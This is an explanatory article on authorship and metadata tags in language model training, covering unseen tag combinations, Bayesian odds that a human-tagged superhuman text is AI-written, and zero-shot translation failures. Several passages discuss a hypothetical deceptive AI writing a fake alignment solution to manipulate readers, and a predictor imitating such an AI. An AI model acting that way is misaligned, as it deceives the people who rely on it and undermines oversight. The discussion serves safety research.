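# Authorship tags paired with quality levels or dates never seen with them in training

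## What authorship tags are and what it means to leave the training data

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers make one by gathering an enormous collection of documents and adjusting the program's internal numbers until the true continuations in that collection get high probabilities. The result is a predictor, a model trained to continue a text as the training data would. Developers may also mark each training document with a tag, which records a fact about the document such as its source, date, language or quality. An authorship tag records whether a human or an AI wrote the document.

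After training, a user can supply the tags and have the predictor generate the text. The user can choose a combination of tags that no training document carried, such as "human author" with a quality no human has reached, or with a date in a future year. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, proposed steering powerful predictors towards human authors for safety, so the first combination is of practical interest.

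### How a tag becomes a condition

Write x for a document and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on for its tokens, the words or word fragments in which the model reads and writes. The probability of the whole document is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The bar means "given". Training minimizes the loss, which is the sum, over the whole collection, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

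When every document starts with a tag c, each factor in the product is also conditioned on c, and the model learns p(x | c), the probability of the text given the tag. With several tags, it learns p(text | tags). The model processes a tag like any other token or short string of tokens, and it learns to use the tag because documents with different tags continue differently.

A simplified case from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, brings out what the tag changes. Let the collection mix two sources f, Wikipedia and Reddit. An untagged predictor has to work out the source from the words so far, and its prediction is an average over both possibilities:

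p(next | context) = Σ p(next | context, f) · p(f | context)

Without a source tag, a few Reddit-like sentences raise the weight on Reddit, p(f | context), and make the predicted text after them more Reddit-like. If a tag at the start names the source, this weight drops out of the prediction, and the sentences no longer affect which source is imitated. This is true of an ideal predictor with tags it knows, but the sentences can still influence which source a real network imitates.

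Conditioning on explicit attributes is older than large language models, but Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, gave it the form that later work builds on. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 140 gigabytes of text, placing tags called control codes before the text so that a user could later request the attributes they marked. Most of the codes came from information already attached to the data. Every passage began with a code for its domain, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. A review could also carry its star rating, and many web pages began with their own address, which often contains a date. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a horror story under one code and a four-star product review under another. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair when the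 address contained 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

CTRL also gives an early example of a request outside the training data. Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a politics forum with an opening in French, a pairing they could not find in the training text, and got a French political post in the format of a forum entry. This is one sample chosen for display, and CTRL was not scored on new combinations until later.

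Tags have since been used in training on a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 196 billion parameters trained with a readable metadata header before each example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the loss covered both the header and the text. After that it covered only the text, though the header stayed in the input. This change matters for requests that combine tags in unseen ways, because a model that must also predict the headers learns which tags occur together and which never do.

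Tags can also describe quality. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) put scores for educational value before the text of web documents. An automatic grader assigned the scores on a scale of 0 to 5. With scores given to a tenth of a point, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the test performance that ordinary training reached after 100 billion. Scores rounded to whole numbers made no noticeable difference. An authorship tag would be another field alongside the score.

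### Unseen combinations and out-of-range values

Take a collection in which every document carries an author tag and a quality tag, in these proportions:

| Author | Ordinary quality | Superhuman quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human | half of all documents | (empty) |
| AI | a quarter | a quarter |

The three filled cells are the training support, the set of attribute combinations that occur in the training data. "Human, superhuman quality" is an unseen combination. The collection contains documents by human authors and documents of superhuman quality (a chess engine's analysis would count), but no document that is both. Compositional generalization means handling such a request correctly by recombining what the model learned about each attribute. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability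 and requires every attribute in a test combination to occur somewhere in training. A model may therefore be tested on "negative, male" after training on "positive, male" and "negative, female".

Without the AI documents of superhuman quality, the table would have no "superhuman" documents at all, and the same request would use an out-of-range value. The wording of a request therefore doesn't settle whether it involves a new combination of known values or an out-of-range value; that depends on what the AI authors in the collection had written. A future date is clearly out of range, because nothing in the collection is dated after its last day, apart from fiction and mislabelled documents. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) makes the same distinction for pictures of coloured digits: a model that has learned ten colours may be expected to produce a new pairing of digit and colour,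 but not an eleventh colour.

The two kinds of request can differ greatly in difficulty. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators from scratch on simple shapes, with the requested properties given as explicit values. One set of models learned the position and size of a circle from three quarters of the possible pairs. On the missing pairs, they drew the right size 99.7% of the time. When the size lay outside the training range, accuracy on size fell to 21.8%. Unseen pairs can also be hard. Models trained on three quarters of the possible pairs of shape and number of objects got the shape right in only 10% of the new ones.

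### Why the loss leaves the empty cell open

One might expect enough training to settle what belongs in the empty cell. It cannot, and the reason lies in how the loss weighs errors. Adapting a derivation by Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, to a pair of tags a and b, the average loss comes to

constant + Σ p(a, b) · D(a, b)

where the sum runs over all pairs of tags and D(a, b) measures how far the model's distribution of texts for that pair lies from the true one. Each error counts in proportion to how often the pair occurs. "Human, superhuman" occurs with probability zero, so its term vanishes whatever the model would write there. Nor is there a true answer in the data to be wrong about: p(x | a, b) is p(x, a, b) divided by p(a, b), which here is zero over zero.

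Müller and colleagues show the effect in about the smallest setting possible. They trained 100 small networks to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. The networks differed only in their seed, the random numbers that training starts from. All of them learned the two answers, but their outputs differed for inputs between 0 and 1, where they had no training data. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs put some data in that gap and made the networks far more alike.

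Sethi and colleagues' image generators varied in the same way. Ten of them, again identical except for the seed, learned to draw an arrow at any angle from 45° to 315°. All ten were perfect within that range, so a developer who looked only at the training results could not have told them apart. Outside it, four kept their average error below 2°, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three by more than 30°. A better fit to the training data does not guarantee better results outside it either. In an experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), networks learned a wave pattern inside a ring and then had to continue it further out. The configuration that fitted the pattern best inside the ring was among the worst outside it.

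The model's prediction for the empty cell therefore depends on its tendency to prefer some ways of fitting the data over others. For simple kinds of network, that tendency is partly known. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) recounts a result for functions of yes-or-no inputs when part of the domain is withheld from training: random feature models pick the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data they saw. Suppose a single number depends on author and quality, and three of the table's four cells are filled. The lowest-degree polynomial then adds an effect of the author to an effect of the quality, which determines the fourth cell in the way a user of tags would hope. No comparable theorem covers large language models, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that if all we know about a model is that it learned to predict, it could do anything outside its training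 distribution.

### The recombination formula

There is a standard account of what the right answer in an empty cell would be. By Bayes' rule, p(x | a, b) equals p(a, b | x) · p(x) / p(a, b). Suppose a and b are independent given x, meaning that for anyone who has the text in hand, learning the author gives no further information about the quality. Then p(a, b | x) splits into p(a | x) · p(b | x). Applying Bayes' rule again to each factor gives

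p(x | a, b) = [p(a) · p(b) / p(a, b)] · p(x | a) · p(x | b) / p(x)

The bracket does not depend on the text. If a and b are also independent overall, it equals one. Dropping it leaves the recombination formula:

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) · p(x | b) / p(x)

Each term on the right involves at most one tag, so a model could in principle compute the product for a pair of tags that never appeared together in its training data. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2024) derives the same kind of product for discrete tokens, the units that language models use.

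Both independence conditions need stating because, as *Z-Magic* (2025) points out, independence overall does not imply independence given x. Author and quality might be unrelated across a whole library, but a particular page might be either a human's best work or an AI's careless work. Learning who wrote that page would then also tell us about its quality.

Overall independence does not hold in the table above, because one cell is empty. Human authors make up half the documents and superhuman work a quarter, so independence would put an eighth of the collection in that cell. The formula therefore has to describe a wider population in which author and quality vary independently, and from which the training data are a biased sample. That population is easy to imagine for colours and digits, but it is less clear what it would contain for human authors of superhuman work, since that cell is empty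 by definition and not by an accident of collection.

The lopsided sample also makes the formula's inputs unreliable. Every human document in the table is ordinary, so p(x | human) gives superhuman text almost no probability, and the formula has to multiply and divide tiny error probabilities. Suppose there are four types of text, classified by voice (human or AI) and quality (ordinary or superhuman), and two predictors. The first spreads its errors evenly, putting 0.1% on each wrong type. The second makes errors in voice and quality independently, with a 0.1% chance of each. They fit the training data almost equally well, putting 99.7% and 99.8% on the right type. When the formula is used to generate "human, superhuman" text, the first predictor produces superhuman AI text 57% of the time, ordinary human text 29%, and the requested superhuman human text only 14%. The second produces the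 requested text 99% of the time.

Real models have behaved more like the bad case. When Gaudi and colleagues trained an image generator on all pairings of digit and colour, it drew the requested pair 99.98% of the time. A model trained on only some of the pairings drew the requested pair 33% of the time when asked for unseen ones, and combining its single-attribute predictions by the formula gave 7%. Their explanation is that the model's representation of each digit had come to include the colours that appeared with it in training. Adding a training penalty that pushed the attributes towards independence given the image raised the 7% to 52%. In a test on photographs of faces, the training data covered every combination of gender and smiling except smiling men. A standard model asked directly for smiling men produced them 2.5% of the time.

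Even when every term in the formula is exactly right, it can fail to produce what the user means. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a counterexample that amounts to a row of n lamps, where each training picture has exactly one lamp lit. If the user asks for all the lamps at once, the likeliest picture under the formula has every lamp at 1/n of full brightness. This happens because the formula divides by p(x), an average over pictures that each already have a lamp lit. If it divides by the distribution for a dark background instead, all the lamps come on fully.

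### What a predictor may do with the request

A predictor asked for "human author, superhuman quality" can respond in four ways.

- The tag holds. The text reads as a human's and is better than any human has written.
- The tag is overridden. The output follows the content, or a habitual pairing, instead of the tag. Superhuman work always came from AI authors, so the text turns out to be an AI's in all but label.
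- The model reverts to typical output. The unfamiliar request loses its force, and what comes out is an average document or the nearest familiar case. The small networks of Müller and colleagues did something similar when their inputs became improbable enough, copying the nearest example they had.
- The model infers an unintended explanation. It treats the tags as evidence about how such a document could have come to exist, and settles on a story the user did not have in mind: a labelling error, a hoax, a human who signed a machine's work.

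These explanations can produce similar outputs. If the model writes a competent, unremarkable human essay, the author tag may have overridden the quality tag, the model may have reverted to its average, or it may have treated the quality tag as a boast. Changing one tag while keeping everything else fixed helps to separate these possibilities. If the text stays the same, the tag has no effect on it. If the text changes in a direction nobody asked for, an unintended explanation becomes more likely.

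## A human-tagged document of superhuman quality: how a predictor explains it

Much of the argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* concerns a hypothetical paper titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the task of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and nobody has solved it. Hubinger and colleagues want a predictor to write this paper as human researchers would. They expect text by humans, even very unusual humans, to be fairly safe to read, whereas text that an AI system would write might serve that system's aims. The request therefore pairs a human author with a quality that no human document has reached.

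### The request and the proposed tags

Given only the title, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote a short essay that began by denying that a single solution exists. Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after the Alignment Research Center, a research group. The model now wrote an introduction that promised a full solution but didn't provide one. Both texts were first attempts, not the best of many. The attribution changed what kind of document the model wrote, but the promise is weak evidence that the model could produce a solution.

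They compare the process that gathers training data to a camera pointed at the world. A user can specify what the camera would show, such as a title, a date or a web address, but not a fact behind the picture, such as the correctness of a solution. An authorship tag likewise specifies only that the document is labeled "human", not how it came to have that label.

To give labels more weight, Hubinger and colleagues propose marking every training document with its true date and address. A user could then request a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, with a chosen date in the metadata. They hope this would produce the model's best attempt at such a post, rather than a present-day imitation of one. They prefer to put the address and date, in random order, in a block between two markers, and to insert these blocks at random points in the text. Because a block can also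 follow the text, a user can stop a document anywhere, open a block and read the probability that the model assigns to each address and date. The proposal has no author field, so a trusted address has to stand in for a human author. If developers added an author field, the same method would show the probability that the model assigns to an AI author for text it has just written.

The authors think developers should commit to putting only genuine metadata in the training data, and should make that commitment as obvious to the model as they can. The authors accept false metadata in a request, which is unavoidable because any label on a document that doesn't exist is false. But false labels work only if the model has learned to predict the training collection in particular. A model that has learned to predict any stream of similar text, including requests, would have to allow for users who make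 labels up.

### Why high quality points to an AI author

An exceptionally strong chess game with no record of who played it was most likely played by two exceptional humans if it dates from 1990, and almost certainly by a computer if it dates from 2022. This is true even if the moves are identical, because the inference depends on how often humans and machines each produced games of that strength at the time.

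Hubinger and colleagues expect the same to happen with text because AI systems write a growing share of what is on the internet and are improving. The growing share makes an AI author more likely for any document, and the improvement makes one more likely still for the best documents. They found early evidence in a GPT-3.5 model, though they acknowledge it is thin. The model wrote a bland article called "The future of AI" and ended it by stating that an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author directly under the title, before the article, the model gave the name Sophia. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI, and a line about authorship at the end of an article may be common on AI-written pages.

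A full alignment solution within the next year is improbable however it comes about, so a good predictor of the alignment paper has to weigh improbable histories against each other. In one of them, a deceptive AI wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. The model can predict this even if its training data contains no such AI, as long as it gives some probability to one existing now or by the date of the document. The predictor also does not have to be superhuman to do harm. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow.

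Adding evidence to the request does not always help, because a superintelligence that could fake any observation would also explain that evidence. If the model gives a 1% probability to such a system already existing, a request for something with a probability of 0.1% points towards that system, however many human endorsements the user adds.

### The rival explanations

A predictor can account for a human tag on a superhuman document in at least five ways.

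- **An exceptional human.** The tag is true and the quality is real. The user wants this explanation to win. (An ordinary human with extraordinary luck is a variant of it.)
- **A mislabelled AI text.** The quality is real and the tag is false.
- **A human under an AI's influence.** A person wrote the document and the tag is literally true, but an AI supplied the ideas, either as an open collaborator or by manipulation.
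- **Fiction.** The author is human and the quality is a pretence. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a good April Fools' post, as Hubinger and colleagues remark.
- **A prompt.** Somebody typed the heading to get an answer out of a language model. Training data contain many such prompts, and the likeliest continuation of one may be more prompt.

Extra observations can make fiction an unlikely explanation. The user can specify that the textbook stayed online after 1 April, that specialists elsewhere analysed it in detail, and that known researchers endorsed it with cryptographic signatures. But evidence that the work is good does little to show who wrote it. As fiction becomes less probable, the remaining explanations gain probability in proportion to what they already had, so if an AI author was more probable than a human one, it remains so.

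The prompt explanation is harder to remove, because some things are easier to check than to fabricate. Nobody can make up the prime factors of a sufficiently large number, for example, and a model could detect a supposed observation that fails such a check. Hubinger and colleagues therefore have little hope of disguising the request. They would prefer a model that can recognize a prompt and still write what its training data would most likely contain if the described situation were real. Commercial developers need this too, since a model that only continues its users' questions without answering them is useless.

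### A calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Humans wrote 90% of the documents in a collection and AI systems wrote 10%. One human document in a billion reaches the requested quality, as does one AI document in ten thousand. All human documents carry the human tag, and 1% of the AI documents carry it by mistake (the tag error rate). Assume for now that these mistakes are equally common at every level of quality.

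For a document with the requested quality and a human tag, Bayes' rule gives the odds of an AI author as

(0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.000000001 × 1) ≈ 111 to 1

An ideal predictor would therefore write as an AI author in about 99% of its samples. Without the tag, the odds of an AI author would be about 11,000 to 1, and a tag with a 1% error rate can reduce those odds only by a factor of 100.

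The two authors are equally likely when the numerator equals the denominator, which happens at

tag error rate = (0.9 × 0.000000001) / (0.1 × 0.0001) = 0.00009, or 0.009%

So the human author becomes the better explanation only if fewer than about one AI document in 11,000 carries the wrong tag. Changing one or two inputs at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Odds | Break-even tag error rate |
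|---|---|---|
| None | 111 to 1 for an AI | 0.009% |
| Tag error rate of 0.1% | 11 to 1 for an AI | 0.009% |
| Tag error rate of 0.001% | 9 to 1 for a human | 0.009% |
| AI systems wrote half of all documents | 1,000 to 1 for an AI | 0.001% |
| One AI document in 100 reaches the quality | 11,111 to 1 for an AI | 0.00009% |
| Lower quality: one human document in a million, one AI document in a thousand | 1.1 to 1 for an AI | 0.9% |
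| Still lower: one human document in ten thousand, one AI document in a thousand | 90 to 1 for a human | 90% |

The share of AI documents matters less than the gap between how often humans and AI systems reach the quality. Raising the share from a tenth to a half multiplies the odds by nine, while the gap can change them by many thousands. In the last row, the AI is still ten times as likely as a human to reach the quality, yet even a very unreliable tag is enough to favour a human author. Chess in 1990 was an extreme case of this kind. No machine played at the top level, so a mislabelled game could hardly mislead anyone.

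Assuming that mistakes are equally common at every level of quality overstates the tag's reliability. People have more reason to put their name on a brilliant machine text than on a mediocre one. A collection could have an overall error rate of 0.001% but a rate of 5% among its best AI documents. The odds would then be 556 to 1 that an AI wrote the document, even though an audit of the whole collection would find almost all the tags correct.

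Even if every tag is correct, the ideas in a human-tagged document of superhuman quality could have come from an AI. Suppose that one human document in ten million is a person's honest write-up of a superhuman result by an AI, and one in a billion is superhuman work by humans alone. The odds are then 100 to 1 that the ideas came from an AI.

### What the AI mathematics of 2026 changes

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in January 2023, chess was a natural example because few other fields had superhuman machines. Mathematics now provides another. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) announced three discoveries by its models. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Human mathematicians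 had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The AI proof covers every dimension. OpenAI's models produced it on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, followed a day later.

An unsigned proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension is now like the superb chess game in 2022. A predictor would have good reason to expect a human name on it if its training data ended in 2025, but not if they included October 2026.

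The proof was one of many successes. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as solved in full and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription at the time. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

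These figures can't simply replace the invented ones, because one success in eleven attempts at hard problems is not the share of all AI documents that reach a given quality, and most AI text is not mathematics. Counting papers is more useful. Suppose, to invent one more number, that human mathematicians published 100 papers of comparable weight in the same year. AI systems would then have written 88% of the papers at this level, up from none a few years earlier. With a tag error rate of 1%, about seven of the 722 AI papers would carry a human tag, compared with 100 papers by humans. The odds that a human-tagged paper was written by a human would still be 14 to 1, and the break-even error rate would be 14%, well above the assumed 1%.

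The release alone would therefore not make a human tag on an excellent mathematics paper implausible, because human mathematicians sometimes solve famous problems and OpenAI labelled its papers openly. The tag becomes implausible when the request goes beyond anything humans achieve, such as hundreds of major problems solved in one batch.

Two developments may weaken it further. OpenAI plans to release the model, after which anyone with a subscription might obtain a remarkable proof in an afternoon and sign it. That would raise the tag error rate where errors do the most damage. The company has also asked outside experts to organize groups of mathematicians to work through the new results, since it regards the manuscripts as "raw research data". If those groups publish explanations under their own names, the tags will be accurate even though a machine made the discoveries. Later predictors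 will learn from these documents that human authorship and superhuman mathematics often go together, and why.

None of this gives a rate for alignment research. A predictor might carry the lesson over from mathematics, or it might treat the two fields as unrelated, like chess and poetry. In mathematics, the user also doesn't have to trust the author, because Lean can check a proof whether a person or a machine wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues considered asking only for machine-checkable proofs but thought it unpromising, because almost nothing that people want from a powerful AI has a formal test. There is still no such test for a solution to alignment.

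### Making a human author more likely

The most direct remedy is to keep the tags strictly accurate. In the example, the error rate would have to fall below 0.009%. To confirm that with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to check about 33,000 AI documents of superhuman quality, since only errors on those matter, and find no human tags among them. Because only one in ten thousand AI documents is of that quality, finding 33,000 would mean drawing on some 330 million AI documents.

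Another way to strengthen a tag is to let the training data show which statements the developers have verified. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a predictor whose training text distinguishes "Newton has an apple" from "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, explains that proven theorems go in as facts, while tweets and even claims in scientific papers go in as things that somebody said. The model then has to explain why somebody said them, which may have little to do with whether they are true. An ordinary authorship tag is also something that somebody said. If "a human wrote this" were marked as a verified fact instead, it would rule out a mislabelled text, provided the model interprets that marking in a request as it did in training. It would still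 allow for a human having written up an AI's result.

Developers could also keep AI text out of the training data. The model would then train on many documents about AI systems without having to predict the output of one. Hubinger and colleagues hope that it would learn never to predict AI output, whatever it learned about AI in the world. The filter's leak rate then matters in the same way as the tag error rate, because an AI document that slips through looks like all the human ones. If the filter lets through one AI document in ten thousand, the odds in the example are 1.1 to 1 in favor of an AI author. Even one leak also makes "never predict AI text" false as a description of the training data. A stricter version uses only documents from before AI text was common, but this excludes everything written since. No filter removes text that humans wrote under an AI's influence.

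Another approach is to change the world that the request describes. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model might infer from unusually good alignment research that the whole field is further along. If human researchers in that world reach the requested quality a thousand times as often, the odds move from 111 to 1 for an AI to 9 to 1 for a human. The user can encourage this inference by describing decades of careful work, or events that hold AI back, such as a collapse in chip production. Their most drastic suggestion is a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. But each such event makes the request less probable, and once its probability falls below that of a hidden superintelligence, adding events does more harm than good. A description of an alternative past may also contradict the model's training data about the real one, which the model may treat as a sign of fiction or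 tampering. Hudson (2024), in *The Case for Predictive Models*, concedes that models may need extra training to handle such hypotheticals.

The remaining option is to ask for less. In the lower rows of the table, a modest cut in quality raises the human rate much more than the AI rate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a list of requests, from likely to unlikely, and going down it only as long as the answers improve. Going further makes an AI author more probable and brings no benefit. A user can also split a large project into many small requests, each plausible for a human. The answers must then stay out of later requests, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work than research that takes a year. Making many requests also increases the chance of getting a deceptive AI's text at least once. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance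 of yielding such a text, a user can expect about one per thousand requests.

Asking for less means giving up part of the original request, which Hubinger and colleagues accept. They think careful conditioning might safely reach what the best conceivable group of humans could do, but that asking for more than any human society could achieve essentially guarantees an AI author.

### Whether a trained network reasons this way

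This explanation describes an ideal predictor, which infers the hidden causes of a document and weighs them correctly. Hubinger and colleagues introduce that predictor as a way of thinking about language models, but they also say a model might be something else, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb. Hudson, one of the paper's authors, says such a model could be powerful and still generalize poorly, because it would not understand causes. Hudson expects models to develop that understanding before they become dangerous, since it is so useful for prediction.

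The direct evidence is weak. The samples from GPT-3.5 are single texts, tests with future dates gave erratic results, and the models had been fine-tuned. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes the ideal solution to training a model on human ratings as the original predictor conditioned on what people prefer. It treats as a stronger claim the idea that models trained this way in practice are best seen as conditional predictors.

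According to Hudson, the 2023 paper got a mostly positive response but little discussion, and most of its authors moved on to other work. The sharpest criticism is in the comments on Hudson's post, where one commenter argued that the plan can beat ordinary training on human ratings only if models generalize almost exactly as the theory describes and users understand what their prompts condition on. Users who just try prompts until the output looks better don't have that understanding. The critic also objected that developers would have to wait for larger and riskier models before conditioning alone could match what smaller ones do after other training. A defender agreed with much of this for current models, but expected the larger ones to arrive anyway and to bring new problems, such as predictions of manipulated observations and predictions that affect their own outcome. Another commenter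 still considered a predictor that imitates a deceptive AI a huge and important problem. The critic thought it plausible that models keep generalizing somewhat like conditional predictors even after reinforcement learning.

How much the objection matters depends on how accurate the tags are. In a billion documents with the example's proportions, AI systems wrote 10,000 of superhuman quality, 100 of which are mistakenly tagged as human, and humans wrote about one. The combination "human, superhuman quality" therefore contains about a hundred documents, nearly all by machines, and a network can learn from ordinary training what such documents look like, without reasoning about hidden causes. If the developers correct every tag, at most one document with that combination remains, and the training data hardly constrain the network's answer.

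## Translation models given pairings of tags they never saw

Machine translation offers a direct test of how trained networks handle combinations they never saw in training, because wrong answers are easy to recognize. A multilingual translation model is a single network that translates between many languages, with a tag specifying the output language. Most training data pair English with another language, so a model may have learned Spanish to English and English to French without ever seeing a Spanish sentence translated into French. When given a Spanish sentence with a French tag, models often respond in English or repeat the Spanish, which researchers call off-target translation.

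A 2019 translation experiment at Google was more encouraging. The researchers tagged the French side of each training pair as either originally written in French or translated into it. They then gave the model sentences originally written in English and asked for French with the "original" tag. No real pair has original text on both sides, since at least one side is always a translation. The tag still changed the output as intended, and readers slightly preferred the result.

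### How the input language overrides the tag

In ordinary training data, both the tag and the input language help predict the output language. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, attribute off-target translation (output in the wrong language) to models that rely on the input language instead of the tag. Ideally, the tag determines the output language, and the input sentence determines only the meaning.

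The mutual information I(i;z) is the amount by which knowing i reduces the uncertainty about z, and I(j;z) is the same quantity for the tag. In a collection in English, French, Spanish and German, with equally many pairs in each of the six directions into and out of English, half of the outputs are in English and a sixth are in each of the other languages. The uncertainty about z is then 1.79 bits. The tag removes all of it, so I(j;z) is also 1.79 bits. The input language removes exactly 1 bit, because it determines whether the output is English.

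A network can therefore fit these data perfectly either by following the tag every time or by writing English for every non-English input and following the tag only for English inputs. Both rules produce the same language on every training example, but different languages when a user asks for a translation from Spanish to French. As Gu and colleagues point out, nothing in ordinary training stops the network from learning to depend on the input language.

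They trained models on Europarl, the translated proceedings of the European Parliament, in these four languages and under many settings. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. In the trained directions, nearly all the models did as well as models built for a single language pair. In the unseen directions, the scores varied widely, and one variant of the network failed completely.

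One of these models processed four times as many examples per training step as the default. During its training, I(i;z) rose and the BLEU score on unseen pairs fell. Gu and colleagues explain that I(i;z) tends to rise more under settings that make translation easier to learn, so a setting that helps the trained pairs can harm the unseen ones. In an example from United Nations documents, English words began to appear in a model's Chinese translation of a Russian sentence as training went on, and by the end of training the model wrote only English.

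Translation often kept improving on trained pairs while it got worse on unseen pairs. A developer who keeps the version that scores best on trained pairs may therefore keep one that ignores the tag. Gu and colleagues chose versions using a score that also measures how well the outputs for unseen pairs read as text in the requested language. This score requires no reference translations for those pairs.

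Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, had already found a similar failure in a model for English, French and German. Given French sentences with a German tag, the model produced German 54% of the time, French 34% and English 12%. When the output was in the right language, it was nearly as good as a translation made in two steps through English, scoring 0.5 BLEU lower in one direction and 2.7 lower in the other. So the model could often translate between French and German, and much of the problem was that it did not reliably connect the tag with the output language.

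### Two ways to strengthen the tag

Gu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was decoder pretraining, where the decoder is the half of the network that writes the translation. For the first 20,000 training steps, they replaced everything the decoder receives about the input sentence with zeros, so it had to learn to write each language with only the tag to indicate which one. This raises I(j;z) before the input language can have any influence. Normal training followed.

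The second remedy, back-translation, creates artificial examples for the language pairs that have no training data. To get Spanish-to-French pairs, a model translates real French sentences into Spanish, and the developers then train on translating the Spanish back into the original French. Once every language has been translated into every other, the input language is almost useless for predicting the output language. The table gives average BLEU scores on the unseen pairs and compares them with those of a model trained on real data for every pair.

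| Training data | No remedy | Decoder pretraining | Back-translation | Real data for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 29.4 | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.4 |
| IWSLT (recorded talks) | 17.0 | 22.3 | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| MultiUN (United Nations) | 15.0 | 30.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 |

The paper's summary gives a single range of 4 to 22 BLEU for the gains from the two methods. That range fits back-translation, whereas decoder pretraining alone gained about 3 to 16. The smaller gains are more informative about unseen combinations, because back-translation gives the model examples of every combination. After decoder pretraining, the model still has no examples of the missing combinations, yet the tag works much better.

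Neither remedy is easy to apply to the pairing "human author, superhuman quality". Back-translation works because the output in each artificial pair is real French and only the input is synthetic. Nobody has real superhuman text by humans to use as the output. Decoder pretraining works because the developers can blank out the input that overrides the tag. In a document by a single author, the quality is part of the text the model has to write, so the developers cannot remove it in the same way.

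A cruder remedy is to limit how closely the network can fit its training data. Arivazhagan and colleagues did this by raising dropout, the share of the network's internal signals randomly switched off during training, from 0.1 to 0.3. German-to-French translation improved from 17.0 to 21.6 BLEU, but every trained direction lost between 2.5 and 3 points. They had more success with an extra training penalty that pushes the model to represent a sentence the same way in every language. This brought the unseen pairs level with two-step translation, with little loss on the trained ones.

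### Off-target rates and the position of the tag

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) later measured how common this failure is in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a model to translate between English and ten other languages, then tested it on the 90 directions that do not involve English. On average, 29% of the outputs were in the wrong language, and from Turkish to Gujarati 95% were. Of the outputs in the wrong language, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the input. Given a French sentence about an Australian opinion poll and a German tag, the model produced a good English translation. It overrode the tag in favour of the pairing it had learned, since every French sentence in training had an English translation.

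Scarce data explain only part of this. Directions between two languages with plenty of data had a higher off-target rate (27%) than directions from those languages into ones with little data (21%). The model also wrote in the wrong language more often when the two languages' vocabularies overlapped more. Chen and colleagues think that shared word fragments weaken the link between the tag and the output, because a shared fragment doesn't identify the language being written. When they gave each language its own fragments in the decoder, the off-target rate fell from 29% to 5%. But when they separated the fragments on the input side too, the rate rose to 84%. They suggest that the network then learned a direct link from input language to output language and ignored the tag.

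Even the position of the tag can also decide whether it works. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared four arrangements in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*. The tag for the requested language came either before the input sentence or before the output, and some models also had a tag for the input language. The table shows the share of outputs in the wrong language for language pairs not seen in training.

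| Arrangement | Europarl | IWSLT17 | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested language, before the input | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Requested language, before the output | 1% | 30% | 58% |
| Input language before the input, requested language before the output | 2% | 49% | 77% |
| Both languages, before the input | 80% | 94% | 65% |

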